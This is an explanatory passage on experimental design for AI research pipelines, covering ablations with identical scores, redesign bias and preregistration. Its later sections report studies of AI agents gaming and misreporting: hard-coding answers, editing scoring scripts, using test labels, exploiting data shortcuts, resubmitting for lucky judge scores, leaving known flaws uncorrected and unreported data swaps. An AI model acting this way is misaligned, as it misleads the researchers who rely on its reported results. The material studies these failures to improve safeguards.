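The second command passes on the number of hidden units but not the dropout rate, so every network gets the default of 0.2. Passing on `settings.dropout` fixes this. She should also delete the default so that the program stops with an error if anyone leaves the rate out again.

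The networks might instead be set to four different dropout rates and still have identical weights. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, turns dropout off when a network is in evaluation mode. If the script switches to that mode to measure the untrained network's accuracy and never switches back, dropout stays off throughout training. Comparing the settings would not reveal this fault. After correcting it, she can count how many units the dropout layer switches off, which should be about 60 per cent at a rate of 0.6 and none at a rate of 0.

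She then reruns the pilot. The four networks may still score 110, because correcting the code does not make the metric finer. But their probabilities should now differ, so she can follow the first branch.

### Why difficulty should come last

In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, the warning leads to a change of difficulty without a step to find out why the scores were identical. Changing the difficulty can hide a bug that the identical scores would have helped to find.

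Suppose an ablation runs the same code as the full method by mistake, and each run has its own seed. On an easy test of 50 messages, all six runs in a three-seed pilot score 1.00. The program prints a warning and then makes the task harder, and accuracy falls to about 80 per cent. Both conditions still run the same code, but their scores now vary by chance. If their errors are independent, the probability that their three-seed averages differ is about 94 per cent. The pilot would then show a nonzero difference, and the full experiment would start.

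That experiment would compare a method with itself and most likely show no clear difference, and the researcher might conclude that the component is unnecessary. If the runs shared seeds, the duplicates would usually still match exactly on the harder task, which would make the bug easier to find.

Changing the difficulty can also turn a measuring fault into a false effect. Suppose a program gives a score of 0 to any run that exceeds a time limit, and the runs in every condition exceed it. On an easier task, the faster conditions finish in time and get real scores, while the slower ones still get 0. The conditions then appear to differ in accuracy when they may differ only in speed.

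Sometimes conditions give the same result because the task really is too hard. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to train a model to guide a robot's grasp. To save computation, the agent shrank the images from 4,056 by 3,040 pixels to 64 by 64 and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. The model succeeded on none of 50 test bins, and the agent declared the hypothesis falsified in its strong form. The original method had succeeded 82 to 91 per cent of the time. A somewhat better or worse version of the agent's model could easily have scored zero too, so restoring some of the resolution and training would have been a sensible repair.

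### How common these faults are in AI-written experiments

The 2025 and 2026 studies described here include several clear cases of an ablation having no effect because of a fault, but they do not report how often this happens. Fei and colleagues sort failures into 45 patterns, none of which is specific to identical conditions. The closest patterns are listed below.

| Pattern | Runs affected, out of 800 |
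|---|---|
| The code differs fundamentally from the method described | 577 (72.1%) |
| The experiment does not test the stated hypothesis | 420 (52.5%) |
| The agent treats a bug or noise as a discovery | 419 (52.4%) |
| Strong baselines or proper ablations are missing | 374 (46.8%) |

These figures show that the circumstances that can make an ablation uninformative are common, but not how often an uninformative ablation occurs. A run can appear in several rows, and many of these runs had other faults. An AI judge assigned the labels. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85 per cent of the patterns the judge reported were correct, and it found about 81 per cent of the patterns the experts identified. Fei and colleagues do not report its accuracy for each pattern.

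One of their cases closely resembles the eight identical zeros in topic T10. An agent rebuilt tauFisher, a method for estimating the time on the body's internal clock from biological data, and tested it on artificial data. Its version predicted about 11.5 hours for every input, however noisy the data was. Predictions within two hours counted as correct, so a constant guess would be right for 4 hours out of 24, or 16.7 per cent of the time, which is exactly the accuracy the agent reported. The agent concluded that the method relies on features found only in real biological data. Listing the individual predictions would have suggested instead that its program was broken.

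In another case, an agent concluded that a mechanism for combining text with other data was "NOT load-bearing". The agent had built the test data using a formula that limited how much the text could contribute. It pointed out this limit in its own review but left the conclusion unchanged.

A third agent compared the energies of two mirror-image forms in a chemical simulation. Its control gave a difference of exactly 0.00 kilocalories per mole, although individual measurements varied by about 9. The program had produced the same 231 molecular arrangements for both forms, so their energies had to match. This agent also recognised the problem and kept the exact zero in its conclusion.

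In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5 per cent), the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and did not correct it, which was the most common pattern in the study. Fei and colleagues suggest that the software around the agent could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

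## Changing or abandoning the experiment without choosing its answer

Once the researcher knows why the conditions tied, she can choose a remedy that either keeps her original question or replaces it with a new one.

| Cause | Remedy | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment never applied, copied runs or a measuring fault | Fix the code and rerun every condition the fault could have affected | It stays the same |
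| Task too easy or too hard | Change the difficulty | It now concerns harder or easier cases |
| Metric too coarse | Enlarge the test set | It stays the same if the new cases come from the same source |
| Metric too coarse | Use a finer metric | It may shift, for example from a filter's decisions to its confidence |
| Metric that cannot respond | Use a different metric | It becomes a question about whatever the new metric measures |
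| Conditions really equivalent | Report the tie together with the positive control | The experiment has answered it |
| No affordable remedy | Stop, and report that the conditions could not be told apart | It stays open |

Even a bug fix can favour one condition. Researchers tend to look harder for bugs when they dislike a result. If the spam researcher checks only the losing method's code, she will fix the bugs that hurt its results and leave those in the other method's code. Every condition should get the same checks.

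Changing a test's difficulty can make its results irrelevant in practice. The spam researcher could add messages in which the word "lottery" doesn't reveal whether the message is spam, and her four methods might then differ. But if her users' spam always contains that word, the original tie was the useful result, and the harder test measures performance on mail they never receive.

Changing the metric can even reverse which condition scores higher. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an AI agent data from simulated worlds whose physical laws differ slightly from the textbook versions. One metric was whether the agent's law predicted new data, and another was whether it matched the true law. With altered air resistance, all five runs passed the prediction test, but only one found the true law. With altered gravity, four of five found the true law, but only one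 passed the prediction test, possibly because small errors build up over many orbits.

Dropping the test cases on which all conditions agree widens any accuracy gap between the conditions, even though those cases seem to add nothing. Suppose filters A and B both classify 170 of 200 messages correctly and both get 10 wrong. On the other 20, A alone is right 14 times and B alone 6 times. Accuracy is then 92% for A and 88% for B on all 200 messages, but 70% and 30% if only those 20 are kept.

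| | All 200 messages | Only the 20 disputed messages |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 184 (92%) | 14 (70%) |
| B correct | 176 (88%) | 6 (30%) |
| Gap | 4 points | 40 points |
| Exact test, two-sided p-value | 0.115 | 0.115 |

The gap is ten times as large, but the evidence is the same because the exact test uses only the disagreements in either case. The result also describes a different population, the messages on which these two filters disagree. Identifying those messages requires running both filters, and adding a third filter would change which messages belong.

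### Redesigning until the conditions differ

A pipeline that keeps changing its experiment until the conditions differ will sooner or later get a difference, whether or not one exists. Suppose there is no true effect and each test has a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 5 per cent. One test correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. If the pipeline tries five designs and their results are independent, all five find nothing with probability $0.95^5 = 0.774$. The chance of at least one "finding" is the remainder, 23 per cent. For $m$ designs,

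$$P = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

| Designs tested | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

AutoResearchClaw allows up to 20 rounds of running and analysis, so the last row would apply if every round ended in an independent test of this kind. Picking whichever test, metric or seed crosses a threshold is called p-hacking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that typical pipelines keep no record of the comparisons they discard, so a reader would see only the successful one.

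Tests of different redesigns are not independent when the redesigns share data. Accuracy and log loss calculated from the same predictions will often agree, so testing both adds less risk of a false finding than testing two fresh sets of runs. If ten tests always gave the same result, the chance of a false finding would stay at 5 per cent. However the tests are related, the chance of at least one false finding cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 25 per cent for five tests and 50 per cent for ten.

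That limit assumes that each test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate. A researcher who builds the next test set from messages she knows A classified correctly breaks this assumption, and she could get a "finding" every time.

A design whose metric is stuck at one value cannot produce a false positive. If every score in the first three designs is bound to be 1.00 and the fourth design gives varied scores, the false-positive rate is 5 per cent, not the 19 per cent that the formula gives for four designs. Redesigning until the scores vary is therefore much safer than redesigning until the conditions differ.

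Choosing among designs can also mislead when the effect is real. Suppose a pipeline tests a new method on ten kinds of spam, and the method helps with only one. A final run on fresh data would confirm that improvement, but a paper that left out the other nine kinds would still suggest that the method helps in general.

### What two pipelines chose

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source pipelines, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make such choices. The task was to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and they invented it so that the pipelines' language models could not have seen it in training. They built 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty and told each pipeline to pick four. The datasets had meaningless names, but one version of the prompt listed the best previous score on each, which was higher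 for easier datasets.

The AI Scientist v2 made 18.0 per cent of its picks from the easiest tier without those scores, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance, and 47.1 per cent with them. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference. In 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered.

Datasets with high previous scores leave little room at the top of the scale, so The AI Scientist v2's preference for them makes a ceiling effect more likely. The result is limited because only about a third of that pipeline's research plans named a dataset, but it suggests hiding previous scores from an agent that has to choose a new task, and shuffling the list.

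Luo and colleagues also examined how both pipelines select among several finished attempts when choosing one to develop or report. They collected sets of five attempts that ranked the same way on training, validation and test scores, then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A pipeline should ignore test scores when choosing, so the reversal should not have changed its choice.

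| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both pipelines shifted towards choosing attempts with good test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. If such a pipeline redesigned an experiment several times, it would probably keep the version with the most flattering result.

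In some runs the pipelines also replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, and did not always report this in their papers. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three runs on data in which 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels were deliberately wrong. However, the researchers found no evidence that either pipeline chose between two metrics based on which gave the better score.

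The wording of an agent's instructions can also affect the result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), AI agents ran nearly 5,000 analyses, each testing a given hypothesis on given data. Agents encouraged to search for a supportive analysis backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that it was implausible. A difference remained among the analyses that passed an audit. Simply telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible had a much smaller effect. A prompt for a redesign should therefore tell the agent to bring scores below the ceiling, not to make the conditions differ.

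### Setting the difficulty from the baseline

The simplest safeguard is to set the task's difficulty using the baseline alone. The researcher adjusts the task until the baseline scores, say, between 60 and 85 per cent, and only then runs the other conditions. She can see from the baseline's score how much room there is for improvement, but she has not seen how the new method scores, so she cannot choose the difficulty to produce the difference she wants.

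However, she has to adjust the kind of message rather than pick messages one by one. Suppose the baseline and another filter each classify 90 per cent of 1,000 messages correctly and make their errors independently. If she keeps only the 100 messages that the baseline got wrong, the baseline scores zero and the other filter, which is equally good, scores about 90 per cent. New seeds may not correct this, because the baseline may well get many of the same messages wrong again. A category such as "spam without the word lottery" avoids the problem because it does not depend on any filter's answers.

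The baseline also needs fresh runs once the difficulty is chosen. If she tried ten difficulty levels and kept one where the baseline scored badly by chance, reusing that score would bias the comparison in favor of every other method.

The drawback of this safeguard is that the other conditions may still be stuck at the top or bottom of the scale. If the baseline scores 85 per cent and three new methods all score 100, she learns that each beats the baseline but not how they compare with each other.

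### Looking at the scores without their labels

A program can check the scores from every condition by pooling them without method names and reporting only the average and the spread. This would have been enough for the original spam experiment, since a reader can tell from twelve scores of 1.00 that the metric is stuck without knowing which method produced each score. Finding exact duplicates requires the labels, but the program can make that comparison itself and report only whether any two conditions match.

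Clinical researchers use a related method. Wittes and Brittain (1990), in *The role of internal pilot studies*, proposed treating the first part of a trial as a pilot. The investigators then re-estimate quantities such as the variance and recalculate how many patients they need, but keep the first patients' data in the final analysis. In a simulated example, this had a negligible effect on the false-positive rate.

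Their procedure still uses some information about the groups. As Szabo, Wang and colleagues (2012) explain in *Internal Pilot Studies*, estimating the variance within groups requires knowing which patients were treated alike, even if nobody reveals which group got the drug. Gould and Shih published a version without labels in 1992. It calculates one variance, $s_T^2$, from all the patients together. If two groups of equal size differ by $\delta$, the difference adds about $\delta^2/4$ to that variance, so a simple estimate of the noise is

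$$\hat\sigma^2 = s_T^2 - \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference assumed when planning the trial. With a pooled standard deviation of 0.03 and an assumed difference of 0.02, the estimate is $0.0009 - 0.0001 = 0.0008$, or a standard deviation of about 0.028. If the groups do not really differ, the subtraction makes the noise look slightly too small.

In an internal pilot, researchers may change only the sample size, so they can keep the pilot data in the analysis. The spam researcher can likewise keep her pilot runs if she changes only the number of seeds and bases that number on the noise. If she changes the messages or the metric, she can't keep the runs, because their scores come from a different experiment.

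Sometimes even the outcome measure can change safely. In *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, Posch and Proschan (2012) imagine a diet trial that counts the people whose blood pressure rises by 10 mmHg or more. Too few people have a rise that large for any result to be statistically significant. The investigators notice this in the pooled data, before they know who followed which diet, and lower the threshold to 5 mmHg.

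They can then use a permutation test, which shuffles the diet labels many times and checks how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the real one. If diet has no effect on anything they looked at, the labels are unrelated to the pooled data and to any decision based on that data. The shuffles therefore remain a fair comparison, and the false-positive rate stays at its planned level. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Gómez Melis and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result in simulations of a planned rule that uses unlabelled data to choose between two outcomes.

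This protection fails if the pooled data reveal the labels. Posch and Proschan give the example of an investigator who sees the drug level in each patient's blood. In a machine-learning experiment, running time could reveal the labels, because an ablation may run faster than the full method. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) shows that a second outcome can raise the false-positive rate in this way even when nobody sees the labels. The program should therefore report as little as possible. Posch and Proschan also warn that such a change may bias the estimated effect size.

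An AI agent that can open the result files is not blind, regardless of its instructions. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a component that removes the validation data from the file system where AI-written code runs. In tests, the code could not read the data even when it had the exact file path. A pipeline could protect condition labels in the same way, though it would have to run the pilot and the redesign as separate processes. The method cannot hide public datasets, which a program can often load from a software library.

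### Limiting and recording the redesigns

Capping the number of redesigns limits the risk of a false finding. If the researcher allows five designs and tests each at $0.05/5 = 0.01$, the chance of any false finding is at most 5 per cent, even if the tests share data. The multiplier 1.96 in the earlier sample-size formula then becomes 2.58, so keeping the same power takes about 49 per cent more seeds, or about 70 per cent more with ten designs.

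Sargsyan's system uses a budget instead of a fixed cap. Each test has its own significance threshold, which depends on how many tests came before it and when earlier ones succeeded. In an example with five ideas for improving a classifier, the second idea has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails the system's threshold of 0.0025. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41 per cent of the findings were false when every test used 0.05, compared with about 1 per cent under the budget. The target was 5 per cent, so the budget was stricter than necessary and may have rejected some real effects.

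The system's code makes it impossible to run a test without updating the budget, but the budget covers only formal tests. An agent could compare pilot averages by eye and keep the most promising design without changing the budget, so the pipeline also needs a record of every design the agent tried.

Such a record helps other people find problems. Luo and colleagues had an AI model judge whether research projects contained faults such as selective reporting, using sets in which half the projects did. The model was right 51.4 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74.0 per cent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects.

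A log that only lists versions is hard to interpret. PCI Registered Reports is a useful model. It requires authors who change an approved plan to state what changed, why, at what point in the research, and how they protected the study's integrity. For a pipeline, each log entry should also record which scores the agent had seen when it made the change.

### Freezing the design and starting again

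After the last redesign, the researcher can freeze the code, test cases, metric and analysis, then run the experiment with new seeds. Luck in the pilot can influence which design she picks, but it cannot carry over into the new runs.

Suppose a pipeline pilots five designs with three seeds per condition and keeps the one in which the new method is furthest ahead. It then adds 17 seeds per condition and analyses all 20. If no design has a true effect, a test at the 5 per cent level should wrongly favour the new method 2.5 per cent of the time. Including the pilot's scores raises that rate to about 6 per cent, whereas using 20 fresh seeds keeps it at 2.5 per cent.

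New seeds are not enough if she also tuned the task to particular test messages. She may have picked 50 messages that happen to suit one method, which would then have the same advantage on every seed. She therefore needs to hold back some messages of the same kind for the final run. She would discard only 6 pilot runs, compared with 160 in the full experiment, but the extra messages may be more expensive if people have to label them.

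Chauhan's study, from September 2026, applies this separation. A pilot with one run per condition exposed faults in the benchmark and suggested which comparisons to repeat. Because the pilot had influenced the design, Chauhan published its results separately and did not add them to the main study. Chauhan planned 60 runs for the main study: six kinds of physical law, each in a familiar and an altered version, with five seeds per version. The prompts, simulated worlds and pass mark were fixed. Under the protocol, Chauhan could repeat a run if a technical failure ended it before the agent answered, but could not repeat a completed run because its answer was wrong.

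One kind of task then turned out to be degenerate. The agent was supposed to discover an unusual conserved quantity, but the simulation also conserved an ordinary, energy-like one, which the agent repeatedly found instead. Chauhan kept those runs in the overall count but drew no conclusions from them about the agent's reasoning. That task has to pass new checks and run again on all five seeds before it can return to the main analysis.

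Freezing also meant keeping an imperfect metric. The prediction test may have been too harsh on the gravity runs, but Chauhan kept the pass mark and planned extra measures that could not change the original verdicts. The freeze was not complete. After seeing real answers, Chauhan repaired the program that reads the agent's equations, then applied one version to every answer.

The study shows how the procedure works better than it shows what results the procedure gives. When Chauhan submitted the paper, only 23 of the 60 runs had started and just two of the graded runs used familiar laws, so Chauhan did not report the planned comparison between familiar and altered laws. A researcher who does both a pilot and a full replication may run out of time or money before getting an answer.

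### Preregistration and the freedom to explore

Researchers can make the freeze public by preregistering, which means publishing their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this should become standard for behavioural experiments with AI agents as participants. Changing a prompt or a model takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the AI models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

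That argument concerns human researchers who study AI agents, but it applies equally to a pipeline that can rerun its own experiments with little effort. Vaccaro's proposed template would require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. It would also let them register rules for changing the difficulty, such as adding context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20 per cent and switching to a reserve set of harder questions if it is above 90. A researcher who follows such a rule cannot choose the adjustment that helps her hypothesis, because the rule already specifies when to make a change and what to change.

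Vaccaro accepts that planning takes effort and that researchers may have to report an analysis they later consider second best. Rules written in advance can also fail to cover the fault that occurs. For example, no rule about accuracy would have helped with the unintended conserved quantity in Chauhan's simulation.

One objection is that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes an unreported search easy. An independent rerun with fresh seeds would expose a finding that was pure luck, but not a design chosen from hundreds because it favours one answer, since that design would give the same answer again.

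A pipeline could also run every version first and register the winning one afterwards. The template relies on people to disclose their earlier trials honestly. An automatic log could be more reliable if the agent cannot edit it.

The evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from research on people. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered experiments reported smaller effects and more null results than others. Preregistration may explain this difference by reducing selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. Vaccaro did not test whether the template improves experiments with AI agents.

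The strongest objection to all these safeguards is that early research needs freedom to change direction. A researcher who does not yet know which messages are difficult or which metric matters would learn little from a plan she wrote on the first day. Vaccaro answers that the researcher can explore as much as she likes if she labels the results as exploratory and tests any surprising one in a separate, preregistered study. This is reasonable if she can afford a second study. If she can't, she can still publish the exploratory result with the number of designs she tried, and readers can use the formula above to judge how surprised to be.

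### Stopping

Some experiments are not worth repairing. Detecting a small difference might take thousands of labelled messages, or the only task that shows a difference between the methods might be one nobody cares about. The researcher should stop when a repair would take more time or money than the answer justifies, or when it would replace her question with one she does not need answered.

Her report should then describe what the experiment could have detected. For the spam filters, she might write that all four methods scored 1.00 on every seed, and that a filter trained on a tenth of the data did too, so the test could not have revealed a loss of that size.

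The decision to stop can be biased. If a pipeline abandons experiments whenever the new method falls behind in the pilot, the published experiments will be mostly those in which the new method looked promising. A stopping rule should depend on factors such as cost, noise and the positive control, not on which condition is winning. Abandoned experiments also need a public record. When authors withdraw a study after PCI Registered Reports has approved its plan, the platform publishes the plan, marked as withdrawn, along with the reason.

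## When an agent passes the check without fixing the experiment

When a rule requires the primary metric to vary, an AI agent has easier ways to satisfy it than repairing the experiment. For example, the agent could add random noise to the scores to remove the warning about identical values, which would be specification gaming. Gaming can also cause a degenerate metric in the first place, though many degenerate metrics have other causes.

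### Three relations between gaming and degenerate metrics

A metric can be degenerate without anyone cheating, as in the spam experiment. Liu and colleagues also describe nothing to suggest that an agent produced topic T10's eight zeros to earn a better score. Agents sometimes handle such failures well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), a post from the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes research tasks that the team gave to groups of four to six Claude agents. One task was to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that further training would not remove it. Scores reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the agents built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team considers this the most successful of its three case studies, and a rerun with one fewer agent went similarly.

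An agent can also produce the degenerate metric by gaming the test. Suppose it writes a function that all four spam filters use to look up the correct answer to each test message. Every filter scores 1.00, as in the original experiment, but switching to harder messages would no longer help, because the agent could add their answers to the function's list.

Finally, an agent can game the variance check. The table gives invented average scores for three ways of doing this in the spam experiment, with three seeds and 50 test messages.

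| What the agent changes | Baseline | New method | Would the gap return with new seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | There is no gap |
| Adds random errors to the test labels | 0.90 | 0.92 | Only by chance |
| Trains the baseline on five messages | 0.74 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Picks messages in a format that only the new method can read | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes |

In the second row, each message has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong label, redrawn for every run. Both filters still classify every message correctly, so both score about 0.90. Their averages will differ in about 92 per cent of such pilots, and AutoResearchClaw's check would then pass. The last two changes produce a real, reproducible difference, but the researcher can't use it to answer their question.

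An honest redesign can look similar, since it may also involve a new task or a different baseline. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, offer definitions that help to separate the two. They sort breaches of research integrity into 14 types:

- Experiment design gaming means setting up a test, before seeing any results, so that it favours a conclusion instead of giving it a fair chance to fail. The agent might do this through its choice of task, metric, data or baseline.
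- Evaluator gaming means raising the score from a fixed measuring program by exploiting how the program works, without improving what it is supposed to measure.
- An outcome-dependent design change is one that an agent makes after seeing results, to favour the outcome.

By these definitions, training the baseline on five messages is experiment design gaming if the agent does it before the pilot, and an outcome-dependent change if the agent does it because the pilot's scores tied. Making the messages harder until a properly trained baseline scores 0.80 is neither, because the new method could still score below the baseline.

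### How often research agents game their scores

Siow and colleagues used two AI reviewers to search the logs of 300 research runs for all 14 types of violation. The runs covered 50 tasks, each attempted by six combinations of a model and agent software. The reviewers found 3,964 violations, and 299 of the runs had at least one.

In 20 of the tasks, the agents had a score to maximise. Agents gamed the evaluator or let the test data shape their method (test-case exploitation) in 48.3 per cent of runs on these tasks. The rate was 88 per cent for machine-learning competitions, which implies about 8 per cent for the mathematical problems that made up the other half. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers deliberately left the competitions' answer files where the agents could open them, though they told the agents not to use the files for developing their methods.

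The 48.3 per cent is an upper limit for evaluator gaming alone on these tasks. Experiment design gaming is harder to estimate, because misdescribed work and inflated claims made up 57.6 per cent of all violations and design gaming shares the remaining 42.4 per cent with eleven other types. Counts for any single type are also less certain than the total. On 60 other expert-annotated runs, the reviewers found 83 per cent of the experts' violations, and 87 per cent of the violations they reported were correct, but they were noticeably worse at naming the right type.

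Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, found gaming in a pilot study of their own. They gave an agent 12 scientific machine-learning tasks from five published benchmarks, each with its paper, original code and data, and asked it to improve the reported score. On five of the 12 tasks they found at least one severe form of gaming. They describe four kinds:

- reporting results on a favourable part of the test set only
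- using test data to choose a model or its settings
- changing the evaluation, for example by inventing a non-standard protocol or editing the scoring script
- hard-coding outputs or copying predictions from earlier runs

Even if the tasks were independent, five out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from 15 to 72 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also point out that an agent can game a check this way without bad intent. Published scientific code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed split between training and test data, so an agent may have to invent its own evaluation.

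### Hard-coded answers, with the metric open and closed

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that gaming can push a metric to the end of its scale. The agents had to write a program that identifies which Quran verses appear in a noisy speech transcript and splits the transcript by verse. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better. A program that does nothing scores 2.0, and the reference answers scored about 0.008 rather than 0 because two labels were inconsistent.

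Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, made three attempts each. In the first study, researchers scored the agents on the same 258 recordings the agents were working with, and a report on each failure included the expected verse numbers. The researchers then counted the verse numbers written directly into each final program.

| Agent | Scores in three runs | Hard-coded verse numbers |
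|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.0875, 0.0852, 0.0621 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Codex | 0.0061, 0.0101, 0.0050 | 39, 19, 41 |

Some hard-coded numbers could be legitimate constants, but one Codex program contained an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. This score would have been of little use for comparing the three Codex programs, because they were all within about 0.005 of one another at the bottom of the scale.

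To close this loophole in the second study, the researchers held back 107 of the recordings for a final test, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the hidden recordings, and isolated each run from the others. No final program contained a hard-coded verse number. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the study can't show which of them mattered. But two of the changes removed the benefit of memorising, so the warning to the agents probably explains only part of the improvement.

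Programs with similar visible scores could still differ on the hidden recordings. Two Codex programs scored 0.0075 and 0.0082 on the recordings they had trained on, and 0.0869 and 0.0793 on the hidden ones. The gap was about ten times as large on the hidden recordings, and the order of the two programs was reversed. That gap may still be due to chance, but a researcher who saw only the visible scores would have had no reason to look for a difference.

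In the second study, Codex had a lower average error than Claude Code in detecting and splitting verses on the hidden recordings (0.085 against 0.121), so its gaming in the first study did not mean that it was the weaker programmer.

### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can reach the end of the scale without writing down any answers if the data contain a shortcut. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted one in each of three prediction tasks. In the first, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one user, and the number to predict is

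$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first term depends on the features $x$, so a model can learn it. The second, $b_e$, is a random offset for source $e$, unrelated to the features. Because the same sources appear in the public test set, an agent can still recover $b_e$ by averaging the training values for that source, which reduces the error almost to the level of the noise. These averages don't help on a hidden test set with new sources.

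Two methods that both use the lookup will tie near the noise level, even if one is much better at learning from the features. The metric would be close to degenerate even though the measuring program worked correctly and the code contained no answers.

The second task has near-copies of test rows in the training data. The third has random binary labels, so the expected accuracy of a legitimate method is 50 per cent. Seven agents attempted all three tasks at three dataset sizes. On average, two AI judges classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as gaming, with rates for individual agents ranging from 20.8 to 76.1 per cent.

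| Task | Share of runs judged as gaming |
|---|---|
| Shared sources | 82.5% |
| Near-copies | 72.5% |
| Coin-flip labels | 16.3% |

The coin-flip task is the closest to a degenerate experiment, because every sound method has the same true accuracy. Agents usually did not submit a gamed solution there. They often read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, but the judges did not count this as gaming unless the final solution depended on it. The judges agreed least on this task, putting the rate of gamed solutions at 11.7 and 21.0 per cent.

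Chance alone could make such a task look informative. The smallest version has 20 public test rows, and a random guesser gets at least 15 right about 2 per cent of the time. An agent that tried 50 random guessers would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that scored that high, by the same calculation as for repeated redesigns.

### Why the risk to the variance check is inferred

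None of these experiments asked an agent to make a metric vary across conditions, so the risk that an agent would game such a check is an inference from how agents have gamed other targets.

The scientific tasks are one reason to suspect this, since an agent that will edit a scoring script to favour its model could also edit one to remove a tie. Another is the earlier finding by Luo and colleagues that The AI Scientist v2 picked easier datasets more often when it could see previous scores. Expected results influenced its choice of task, though that choice made a tie at the top of the scale more likely.

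The most direct parallel is agents exploiting noise in their scores. In another of the Arcadia Impact team's tasks, an AI judge scored drafts of a blog post and gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents noticed and began submitting identical drafts repeatedly, hoping for a lucky score. They went back to doing this after the researchers asked them to try new things. In a third task, an agent submitted more than ten near-copies of one design because only its best score counted. When the researchers questioned a copy of that agent during the run, it said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

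The same tactic would work on a pilot. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true mean. The scores of the earlier pair of classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.002. With that much variation, an agent that kept the best of ten runs for its favoured condition and ran the baseline once would create an average gap of 0.003 between two equally good methods.

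An agent can also pass the check by repeating the whole pilot until one run passes. A pilot with the random label errors described above would usually fail the positive-control test from the five-part pass rule, because a filter trained on a tenth of the data would score about 0.90 like the others. It would fall far enough below the baseline by luck only about 2.5 per cent of the time. But if an agent could run the pilot 20 times and report one that passed, its chance of getting at least one pass would be $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40 per cent. A pipeline should therefore count and record repeated pilots just as it does redesigns.

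### Agents that left the metric alone

Some agents could have gamed an experiment but apparently did not. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), an AI agent redesigned a system in which a second model writes programs for players in two simulated games about cooperation. The agent could change the second model's instructions, its feedback, its library of helper functions and the number of random seeds used in testing.

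Gallego inspected the final pipelines from all 12 runs and found no hard-coded actions, no tampering with the random numbers and no settings fitted to particular test seeds. When trying to improve the worst-off player's result, the agent tended to raise the number of seeds from 5 to 8 and then 12. Going from 5 to 12 seeds reduces the standard error of an average by about 35 per cent. The agent also reran an unchanged pipeline three times to see how much the score moved, as a careful researcher would in a pilot.

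This is evidence against the idea that agents always exploit a metric, but it is narrow. Gallego had frozen the final evaluation to prevent gaming, so the agent could not have edited it. The inspection covered only the pipelines that survived to the end, and every run used the same model as the researcher. Even if the 12 runs were independent, finding no cases of exploitation would be compatible with a true rate of up to 22 per cent.

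An agent can also do harm by taking its metric too seriously. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, report on more than 220 experiments that AI agents ran over twelve weeks for Amazon's book recommendations. One system sorts books into clusters, then splits these into smaller clusters at two further levels. Its main score is

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

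where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ measure how similar the books within a cluster are at each level. The agent discovered that allowing more clusters raised the score. Smaller clusters contain more similar books, but many of the deepest ones ended up with a single book in them and were useless for browsing. The researchers had to limit the design and add a measure of usability.

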